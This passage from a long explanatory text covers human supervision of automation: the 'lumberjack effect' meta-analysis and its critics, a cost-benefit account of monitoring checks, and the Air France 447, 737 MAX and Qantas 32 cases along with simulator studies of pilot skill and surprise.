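Single experiments like these were often too small to be conclusive, so Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis published in 2014. They ranked the machines in each experiment by degree of automation. The work has four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine ranks higher if it does more of the work at a given stage, or if it also takes over a later one. If a relief valve sticks open, a machine could display the drain-pipe temperature, conclude that the valve is open, recommend closing the block valve, or close the block valve itself.

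They then used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how consistently each outcome rose or fell with the degree of automation. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher outcome and −1 if every increase goes with a lower one. Suppose an experiment compares three machines, and people perform significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. In two of the three possible pairs of machines, people perform better with the more automated one, and the third pair is a tie. With the standard correction for ties, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

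| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the machine worked but worsened it when people had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther. The pattern was strongest in six experiments comparing machines that only gather or analyze information with machines that also help choose an action. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. The proposed explanation was that people keep track of a situation better when they choose the actions themselves. Onnasch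 and colleagues therefore recommended keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor takeover would have serious consequences.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the meta-analysis's table of results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The ranks also show only the direction of an effect, so a small but consistent loss of performance would give the same number as a large one. None of the 18 experiments trained participants by letting them experience automation failures, as airlines and nuclear plants can do with simulators, so the average result for takeover may be too pessimistic about operators who have had such training.

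### Professionals in realistic simulators

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the results might hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that designers had little reason to apply them to complex workplaces.

The four experiments with other participants were examined separately. Two used military personnel on tasks at least partly outside their expertise. Routine performance got worse with more automation in one of these and did not change in the other. Airline pilots did better with more automation. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and theirs was the only one of the four experiments that measured performance after a failure.

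Jamieson and Skraaning added their own results from licensed nuclear operators working through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. They compared four levels of automation for the operators' procedures. The level had no significant effect on routine performance or workload. More automation had a large positive effect on situation awareness, the opposite of the pattern in the meta-analysis. Perhaps the automation carried out steps that had kept the operators too busy to follow the whole plant, but the published figures do not show whether this is why awareness improved.

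They also complained more broadly that 65 years of research into dividing work between people and machines had produced imprecise and unreliable predictions. They questioned whether "degree of automation" is a useful concept outside the laboratory. Several airlines had based policies on a ranking of automation levels, then abandoned them because pilots can combine an aircraft's automatic features in ways that don't fit a ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

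Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) renewed the challenge in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, a full-scope simulator study of expert operators. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, measures and results limited what the study could show.

The critics have good grounds for doubting that more automation generally reduces professionals' situation awareness, but much less evidence about how well professionals take over when it fails. The table in their first paper includes no measure of nuclear operators' performance after a failure, and the null result for air traffic controllers comes from one experiment. Licensed operators are hard to recruit in large numbers, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Drivers would be easier to recruit, but Vasta and Biondi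 (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, described earlier findings on drivers' workload and attention as mixed too.

### When a check is worth making

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency itself, arguing that missing a failure does not show that someone was complacent. To show that, they argued, researchers have to work out how often an ideal observer would check the machine and then show that the person checked less often. A supervisor who has ten equally important machines and can look at only one at a time will probably miss a fault that is visible only briefly, even with the best possible pattern of checks.

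A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the machine has failed, d the chance that a check would catch the failure in time, L the loss this would prevent, and C the cost of the check. A check pays if

p × d × L > C.

If the machine fails once in 10,000 operations and a check catches half of all failures, each check has a 1 in 20,000 chance of catching one. Checking is worthwhile only if the loss from a failure is more than 20,000 times the time or money spent on a check. If a check takes ten seconds, 20,000 checks take about 56 hours, so checking would waste time if a failure took only a day's work to repair. For an accident that cost $1 billion, like the one at Three Mile Island, a check would be worth up to $50,000 at the same odds.

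The laboratory results fit this account fairly well. Skitka's students had to notice all 100 events themselves when they had no aid, but the aid announced all but six, so looking at the gauges was much less likely to reveal anything new. In the 1993 experiment, people monitored less well only when checking took attention away from other tasks.

The advantage of the changeable routine is harder to explain by failure rates alone. If its low and high levels matched those of the constant routines, the two groups faced about the same number of failures on average. But a sensible person might check a machine more often after it has changed, because it might change again and its recent record is less useful for predicting what it will do next.

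Commission errors are the hardest to defend as rational. The students guessed that about 18 percent of the aid's instructions were wrong, and they could check an instruction by looking at a gauge or the map. If a check always works, it is worthwhile whenever an error is more than about 5.6 times as bad as having to check. However, the students had little to lose by being wrong, so this calculation does not prove that they checked too little for their own purposes.

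Real supervisors also have to estimate the failure rate, p, and a good record can easily mislead them. As calculated earlier, 5,000 operations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a check is worth making once the loss exceeds 3,400 times the cost of the check, so a supervisor who assumed a rate of 1 in 10,000 would skip many worthwhile checks. The operator who saves time by skipping a check may also not bear the loss, so a sensible choice for the operator can be a bad one for the passengers.

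Understanding affects the catch rate because a supervisor who knows how a machine fails knows what to look for. A supervisor without that knowledge may look just as often and see nothing wrong. The table gives the smallest loss that justifies a check, as a multiple of the check's cost, for a supervisor who catches half of failures and one who catches 1 percent.

| Failure rate | Check catches 50% of failures | Check catches 1% of failures |
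|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 | 10,000,000 |

On these figures, a supervisor who can hardly ever recognize a failure has one-fiftieth as much reason to look for one. Telling that person to check more often would achieve little unless they also learned how the machine fails or had a display that made its failures visible.

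## Air France 447, 2009

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, although its engines and controls were working normally, and nobody in the cockpit identified the stall in the three and a half minutes before the crash.

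Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 meters underwater. The recorders preserved the pilots' voices and about 1,300 flight parameters, but not where the pilots were looking or what they believed, so any account of their reasoning is partly inference. Most of the account below comes from BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### Airspeed, angle of attack and stall

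A Pitot probe is a small tube that faces the oncoming air. The faster the aircraft flies, the more the pressure in the tube exceeds the pressure of the surrounding air, and computers calculate the airspeed from the difference. The A330 has three heated probes. In dense clouds, ice crystals can collect in the tube faster than the heater can melt them. The displayed speed then drops, usually for a minute or two, although the aircraft has not slowed down. In BEA's worked example, an A330 at 35,000 feet shows 97 knots when it should show 272, and its altitude reads about 300 feet too low.

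Angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. A larger angle gives more lift up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and the lift falls. This is a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose.

Pilots can't tell the angle of attack from the nose's angle above the horizon alone, because it also depends on the direction in which the aircraft is moving. With the wings level and no wind, the angle of attack is roughly the nose's angle minus the angle of the flight path. The last recorded values for Air France 447 were a nose angle of 16.2 degrees up, a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent of 10,912 feet a minute. Since 107 knots is about 10,800 feet a minute, the aircraft was descending almost as fast as it was moving forward, so its path was about 45 degrees below the horizon. The angle of attack was therefore about 16 + 45,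 or 61 degrees, which shows that an aircraft can be deeply stalled while its nose points up and its engines are at high power.

At cruising altitude and Mach 0.8, or 80 percent of the speed of sound, an A330 normally flies at an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the stall warning.

### Normal law and alternate law

The A330's computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following a set of rules called a control law. In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall angle, so a pilot can hold the stick all the way back without stalling the aircraft.

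This protection depends on airspeed. The computers compare three measured speeds and ignore one that differs too much from the others. If the remaining two also disagree, or the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law. In alternate law the computers no longer prevent a stall, and the pilot gets only a warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a sound like a cricket.

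On a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder to hold altitude as the speed falls, so they can feel the stall approaching. The A330 in alternate law lacks this cue. If the thrust is too low, the aircraft can slow down and stall without any movement of the stick. The BEA thought this could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognize what was happening.

### From cruise to the sea

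The captain left the cockpit for a scheduled rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC. The copilot flying the aircraft, in the right seat, was 32 and had 807 hours in this type of aircraft. The copilot monitoring him, in the left seat, was 37 and had 4,479 hours in it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and alternate law replaces normal law. The flying pilot takes control and pulls the nose up |
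| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly, then again three seconds later |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| After 2:10:25 | The monitoring pilot notices the climb and asks his colleague several times to descend |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display becomes correct again, at 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
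| Shortly after 2:11 | All three displayed speeds agree again. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet, some 3,000 feet above its cruising altitude |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The warning stops within seconds |
| About 2:12:17 | The flying pilot lowers the nose, and the warning returns |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

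The climb slowed the aircraft. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft gains height by losing kinetic energy, and the square of its speed falls by 2gh, where g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height gained. At Mach 0.8, the aircraft's true airspeed was roughly 461 knots, or 237 meters a second. A climb of 3,000 feet, or 914 meters, would reduce this to √(237² − 2 × 9.81 × 914), which is about 196 meters a second, or 380 knots. The actual loss was larger because drag grew as the angle of attack increased.

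BEA also simulated the first 54 seconds without the flying pilot's inputs. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. As at Three Mile Island, the crew would have done better, at least at first, to leave most of the system alone.

### What stood in the way of a diagnosis

When pilots doubt their airspeed readings, the procedure is to switch off the automatic systems and set a known combination of pitch and thrust, which keeps the aircraft at a safe speed whatever the instruments show. Both copilots said the speed readings were wrong, but neither called for this procedure.

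One reason the crew did not use the unreliable airspeed procedure is that nothing on the screen directed them to it. The flight control computers' check for blocked probes had worked, but the crew saw only the consequences, in a changing list of messages about the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the loss of protections. All three pilots had practiced unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year or so, but in that exercise the speeds disagreed and no messages appeared. Air France's instructions also reserved the procedure's memorized first steps for cases where the fault dangerously affected the flight, and crews tended to associate such danger with flying near the ground.

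While looking for the cause, the monitoring pilot switched the source of his colleague's speed reading, apparently to give him a correct one. But the new source was still blocked, and the old one was about to recover.

The continuous stall warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. They may not have noticed it. Another alarm, for leaving the assigned altitude, had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and BEA cited research showing that people under a heavy workload can fail to notice sounds that conflict with what they see. Alternatively, they may have heard the warning but not believed it, especially if they thought the aircraft was still protected against stalling. No specific visual signal confirmed the warning, because the computers had stopped displaying the stall speed.

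The crew had no display of the angle of attack, and some other cues could have suggested that the aircraft was flying too fast. A message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The aircraft was shaking, which happens before a stall, but pilots had also learned to associate shaking with excessive speed. About 51 seconds after the continuous stall warning began, the pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

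The flight director may have encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up. Its crossed bars on the main display show how to steer to follow the selected mode. The bars vanished when the computers rejected the airspeed readings and returned automatically when two readings agreed. At one point they returned in a mode that called for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about the aircraft's actual rate, and later in one that called for 1,400. Neither pilot mentioned the change. Researchers had studied mode problems of this kind since the 1980s. During the stall warning, the aircraft's pitch stayed close to the bars and on average slightly above them, which is consistent with the pilot following them but doesn't prove that he was.

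The stall warning itself was misleading later on. Airflow sensors are unreliable at very low speed, so the designers had the computers discard the angle of attack when all measured speeds were below 60 knots, to prevent false alarms. Without an angle of attack there could be no warning. The deeply stalled aircraft crossed this threshold repeatedly:

- When the pilot held the nose up, the measured speeds stayed below 60 knots and the warning was silent.
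- When he lowered the nose, the speeds became valid, the angle of attack was still far too high, and the warning sounded.

A pilot who judged his actions by the stall warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and at least twice the flying pilot seems to have responded by raising the nose, which stopped it.

This reversal probably did not cause the accident, because it began only after the aircraft had stalled. By about 2:12 the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and BEA thought that only an extremely purposeful crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. But the reversal made the captain's task harder. He returned to the cockpit just before the stall warning stopped, when the aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it. His colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control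 and tried everything.

### Two failures to handle

The crew faced a loss of airspeed readings and then a stall, and the steps of detection, diagnosis and recovery went differently for each.

The autopilot alarm alerted the crew to the first problem immediately, and they identified the missing speed readings within 11 seconds. They got no further with the diagnosis because they did not connect the missing readings with the other messages or with the procedure. The flying pilot had begun raising the nose before they identified anything. Someone has to fly the aircraft while the crew work out what is wrong, and here control of the flight path failed before they had much chance to diagnose the problem.

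It is unclear whether detection of the stall failed. The flying pilot selected full thrust and tried to keep the wings level, which suggests that the warning had some effect on him. Both actions belonged to the stall procedure he had learned, and he may also have remembered that procedure's pitch of 12.5 degrees, which applies just after takeoff. If so, he was using a rule that works near the ground, where engines have thrust to spare. At his altitude, they had very little. Diagnosis certainly failed, since nobody named the stall. The crew never carried out the main step of recovery, which is to lower the nose and keep it down.

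### The investigators' conclusion

BEA concluded that the surprise of the autopilot disconnecting and the pilots' "willing but chaotic cooperation" quickly led to a loss of cognitive control, and then of physical control. Loss of cognitive control here means, roughly, that the pilots no longer had a shared understanding of events that they could use to plan, and were reacting to each alarm or movement as it came.

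BEA issued 41 safety recommendations, covering flight recorders, search and rescue, pilot training, simulators, the captain's relief, cockpit design and the reporting of incidents. In its analysis, BEA criticized both training and design. Simulator sessions followed scenarios that trainees more or less knew in advance, so they gave no experience of being startled. Pilots practiced stalls at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before the warning is larger than at high altitude. BEA also questioned whether the flight director's bars should reappear automatically. It favored a visual stall signal and a display of the aircraft's overall situation, including angle of attack and energy, and suggested that a continuous stall warning might be better in some conditions.

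### Thirteen crews who did not crash

The best evidence on what went wrong comes from earlier flights that landed safely. BEA examined 13 cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected in all of them.

| | 13 earlier events | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure | None, as far as the records show | No |
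| Stall warning | In 9 events | Yes |
| Flight director's bars returned by themselves | In all the events where they had disappeared | Yes |
| Change in altitude | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents | Climb of 3,000 feet, then fall to the sea |
| Stayed within safe flight limits | All | No |

These crews often misunderstood the failure too. Four did not identify it as unreliable airspeed. In a separate review of crews' accounts of 17 events, two of which were also among the 13, many pilots thought the stall warning did not fit their situation. Crews therefore often failed to diagnose blocked probes, usually without harm. The successful crews held a normal cruising attitude or descended. Five descended deliberately after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet.

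The comparison with the 13 earlier events has limits. BEA could study only events with adequate records, so the sample may leave out rougher flights. Even if the sample were random, 13 safe outcomes would be compatible with a true disaster rate of about 20 percent, which would produce that result about 5 percent of the time (0.8¹³). Most of the earlier stall warnings were also brief and set off by turbulence at cruising speed, and only one followed a distinct movement of the controls. Crews who dismissed those warnings came to no harm, but the crew of Air France 447 had climbed to a point where the warning was urgent.

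One incident outside the group of 13 resembled the accident much more closely. In November 2003, after at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. Several stall warnings followed, and the pilots pushed the nose down hard each time. Over four minutes, the forces on the aircraft varied from almost twice normal gravity to slightly below zero, but its altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The crew of Air France 447 was therefore not the only one to react by pulling the nose up abruptly, but the TAM crew reversed that reaction.

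The safe outcomes may have hidden the danger from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators. They had exchanged information about iced probes and replaced some of them. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path, and they did not learn that crews were not using the procedure. As with the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, specialists had foreseen the failure, but it was largely new to the people who had to handle it.

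### Understanding, startle and practice

A lack of understanding explains part of the accident. BEA wrote that understanding the physics of high-altitude flight could have considerably helped the pilots anticipate how quickly their situation would deteriorate. Even without a speed reading, a pilot who thought about energy would have known that climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute had to slow the plane. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the subject, and pilots were supposed to study it for their licenses. Learning the theory was evidently not enough, as in the PLANT experiment.

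The crew would have had to use this knowledge within about a minute, with alarms sounding. The captain had covered both stalls and high-altitude flight in simulator sessions years earlier, and he did not identify the stall either. His failure is weak evidence against the value of such knowledge, because he arrived late and had missed the events that explained what he saw.

Startle explains the first pull on the stick well, and the TAM flight supports this, but it explains less well why the pilot kept raising the nose for most of the next minute and beyond. The BEA also found the first reaction fairly easy to understand and had more difficulty explaining why he continued. It offered several possible reasons, including concentration on the aircraft's rolling and an earlier wish to climb out of the clouds, but could not choose between them.

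Poor coordination may have allowed the error to continue. The captain had made the less experienced copilot his deputy without saying so in front of both men. Each pilot on an A330 has his own sidestick and cannot easily see what the other is doing. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb, but asked for a descent without giving a target, and went back to the messages when the nose came down a little. BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a summary of its third interim report, noted that nobody made the standard callouts about pitch and vertical speed. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took over the controls, and his colleague silently took them back almost at once. Better teamwork could have stopped the climb even if neither man understood why the airspeed readings had disappeared.

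Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. A pilot who had practiced this would have known how small the stick movements should be, and might not have needed to reason about energy. But the lack of training alone can't explain why Air France 447 ended differently from the earlier events, unless those crews had more such practice, and BEA's comparison doesn't show whether they did. The misleading cues, at least the early ones, can't explain the difference on their own either. Other crews also saw the flight director's bars return and heard stall warnings they didn't believe, and they kept their aircraft under control.

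The comparison therefore counts against the simplest version of the argument from understanding, in which pilots crash because they cannot diagnose an unfamiliar fault. It leaves open a narrower version, in which understanding became necessary later. Once the aircraft had climbed and the stall warning had become continuous, the crew could no longer recover by holding a normal cruising attitude, and someone had to recognize that the nose must come down. The earlier crews never reached that point, so their success can't show whether they would have understood it any better. To find out, researchers would have to startle several crews with the same failure and vary only their training, as some later did in simulators.

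## Flying skill and surprise after Air France 447, 2010 to now

Pilots who leave most of their flying to automation could lose the ability to hold an aircraft steady by hand. They could also lose the mental skills needed for manual flying, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether the instruments agree. After Air France 447, researchers tested both kinds of skill in simulators. The mental skills seem to decline more, although pilots who seldom land also fly less precisely.

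### Hand flying and the thinking behind it

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US carriers fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach with different amounts of automation. The researchers expected pilots to retain hand-eye skills and cognitive skills differently because of a 1971 study in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots could still scan instruments and work the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

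The 747 pilots still flew well by hand, though only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Flying that way during the arrival, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities. During the missed approach, they had more trouble with partial automation than with none. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 12 times in 32 with the flight director and autothrottle on, compared with 2 in 32 without them. Speed errors during the arrival had also led the researchers to suspect a problem with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off.

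The pilots did worse at navigation, which required them to follow radio beacons without the flight management computer. None of them ever practiced this. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how the equipment worked. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot made no such errors.

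The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced the failures.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
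| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots detected nearly every failure, perhaps partly because pilots in an experiment expect something to happen. They diagnosed the failures less reliably, and a correct diagnosis did not guarantee a good recovery. The third failure resembles the one on Air France 447. All but one of the pilots identified it, yet all but one also slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off between 4 and 13 times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, which the pilot of Air France 447 did not do, but only five added thrust. The published figures do not show how many had identified the fault before the first warning.

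Pilots with a larger share of off-task thoughts during the session made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that when pilots stop following the automation, their own ability to do its work decays. That is plausible, but the study had 16 pilots and did not measure their skill before they flew automated aircraft, so it is equally possible that weaker pilots find it harder to keep their minds on the flight.

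### Sixteen landings a month or three

Long-haul pilots make few landings, so they get little practice at flying an approach by hand. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared them with short-haul pilots on an approach without the autopilot or flight director. An airline selected the 126 pilots at random, whereas Casner's pilots had volunteered, and confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same flights, describes the four groups.

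| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24 | 3.5 |

Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul was the best predictor of their flying precision. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or years since flight school. The study's design makes this fairly convincing, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had been out of flight school longer, but had landed about seven times as often in the past month.

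The main weakness is that the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots an A340, so any difference between the aircraft would look like an effect of practice. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, though, and the A340's greater weight, over four times that of the A320, might even help to steady it in gusts.

An earlier analysis by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, measured the loss of skill against licensing standards. In it, 7 of 27 long-haul captains strayed further from the approach path than their license allowed, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. Two equally able groups would show a gap this large about 7 percent of the time, so the pass rates alone are not conclusive. But the captains' typical error was more than twice the first officers', a difference very unlikely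 to be due to chance.

This conflicts with the 747 study less than it seems to, because Casner counted a pilot as off the approach path only when the indicator reached the end of its scale. The licensing limit is a single dot on that scale, so a pilot whose flying has measurably declined by the licensing standard can still pass Casner's.

Pilots may not know how much their manual flying skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation described a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation. Their performance on every maneuver fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, although they believed they had kept a high degree of skill.

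### The same emergency without the announcement

Simulator training can also make pilots look better prepared than they are. Casner, Geven and the airline pilot Kent Williams gave 18 active 747 pilots emergencies that airlines rehearse, including stalls and engine failures on takeoff. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies happened as they did in training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways.

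The pilots evidently knew the responses, since they had just given them, but they lacked practice in recognizing when a response applied. In Rasmussen's terms, they had stored the "do that" half of the rule with a very narrow version of the "if this happens" half. This could also explain why the pilots in Casner's 2014 study who said they practiced puzzling instrument readings in training did no better on the three failures. If their airlines always used the same few failures, the practice may not have carried over to others.

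In *Study of airline pilots highlights the danger of relying on predictable scenarios*, Dolan (2018) reported further research showing that pilots who can do a task when they expect it may not manage it when surprised. A more recent simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, found that pilots who were more startled by an event responded more slowly to a secondary sound task. The most startling scenarios did not reliably slow pilots the most, so workload and other differences between events probably mattered too.

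### Practicing on failures that vary

Researchers in the Netherlands tested whether less predictable training would help. Twenty airline pilots practiced in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. Each flew 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and practiced it in blocks of near-identical runs. The other ten knew at the start of each block only that something would fail. In their runs, the type of failure, its timing, the side it affected and the wind kept changing.

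All 20 pilots then met a problem that combined what they had practiced. The right engine lost more than half its power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost 80 percent of its effect. The aircraft was still flyable at cruising speed, but landing was dangerous. The stronger engine pushes one side of the aircraft forward and its propeller wash adds lift to that wing, so the pilot has to hold the aircraft straight with the control surfaces. The force from those surfaces is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so at 80 knots they produce about 38 percent of the force they produce at 130 knots. A pilot who slows down for a normal landing while adding power can therefore lose control. The safe options are to land fast, use little power, or reduce power on the stronger engine.

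Nobody had taught either group how to land in this condition. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air, and three reacted to losing roll control by adding power, which made the imbalance worse.

The pilots with varied practice were not measurably quicker to name the failures, but they said the events were easier to understand, and they used less power as the aircraft slowed. This is some of the best evidence that understanding improves recovery from a new problem. However, the researchers varied the practice rather than the pilots' knowledge, so other benefits of varied practice could have contributed.

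The benefit did not extend to a separate test in which the airspeed indicator gradually drifted away from the true speed, a problem unrelated to uneven thrust. The two groups did about equally well. This matches the fault-finding experiment that Embrey described, where knowing how a plant worked helped only with new faults that resembled old ones. The Dutch groups were small. The pilots also took the tests soon after practicing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would last through the months between an airline's training sessions.

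### A function the pilots had not heard of: the 737 MAX

Varied practice can only cover equipment instructors know about. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer when the angle of attack became too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings activated it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

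Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash. According to the magazine Flying, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognize an MCAS failure as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault, and so would need no specific training. Pilots stop a runaway stabilizer by switching off the electric motor that moves it, which would also have stopped MCAS. US guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, but congressional investigators later reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

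The assumption was based on the fault occurring alone, but the false sensor readings also produced a stall warning and unreliable speed and altitude readings, while MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts with pauses between them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, criticized this in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its director of aviation safety, Dana Schulze, told HeraldNet that the combination was "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator."

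The NTSB found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessments. It also found that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Its seven recommendations included better methods of checking designers' assumptions about pilots. Both the designers' understanding of pilots and the pilots' understanding of the aircraft were incomplete.

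Three crews are known to have faced this failure on airline flights, and their experiences make it harder to say how much knowing about MCAS would have helped. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They did not know that MCAS existed, but with a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabilizer motor and continued to their destination. The next day, the captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times, but the crew never switched off the motor.

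By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines what the fault would look like and which procedure to use. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. This third crew failed to recover even though they came much closer to a correct diagnosis than the first crew, who had recovered without one. Even so, a warning before the first crash would have given the Lion Air crew a reason to look for the switches.

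### The failures that crews handle

Airline flying has become far safer as automation has spread. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a study of pilot trainees, reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period. It credits training, and better engines, navigation and weather forecasts must also have contributed, so the fall does not measure the benefit of automation. But the fall does show that any harm from automation's effects on pilots has been smaller than the gains from all the other improvements.

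Crews also deal with malfunctions often. A working group on flight-deck automation, which reported to the FAA in 2013, used records from observers in airline cockpits, who noted malfunctions on roughly one in five normal flights, or 200,000 per million flights. Even if all of the 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights began with a malfunction that the crew mishandled, there would be one such accident for every 1.4 million malfunctions.

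Accident reports leave out the other 1.4 million. Crews mishandled nearly every failure in those reports, as in the AIA/AECMA study of engine malfunctions, but that would be true however often crews in general mishandle failures. Estimating how often operators fail requires counting the crews who faced the same problem and landed safely, as BEA did with the 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings.

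Counting the routine malfunctions is misleading in the other direction, because most of them are presumably minor and have a checklist. Suppose only one malfunction in 100,000 is something that neither the designers nor the training covered. A million flights would then include two of these. If they caused all 0.14 fatal accidents, crews would be mishandling 7 percent of the unanticipated failures, despite an almost perfect record overall. The one in 100,000 figure is invented, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. The accident rate is therefore compatible with crews being either very good or rather poor at handling such failures.

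Qantas Flight 32 shows that crews can handle unexpected failures very well. In November 2010, an engine on an Airbus A380 burst minutes after takeoff from Singapore, and the fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. The crew received more than 50 system messages and spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures for them. When the messages called for moving fuel between tanks, the crew decided against it because they did not trust the damaged pipes. They tested how the aircraft handled before the approach and landed with all 469 people on board uninjured.

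The Qantas 32 crew had considerable advantages. Two extra captains and a second officer happened to be in the cockpit, so five pilots shared the work, and the aircraft remained controllable for nearly two hours. The pilots of Air France 447 had about a minute before their situation became much harder to recover from. Qantas 32 is also a selected case, remembered because it ended well. It shows that experienced operators can sometimes improvise successfully when they have time, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

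### What regulators now ask for

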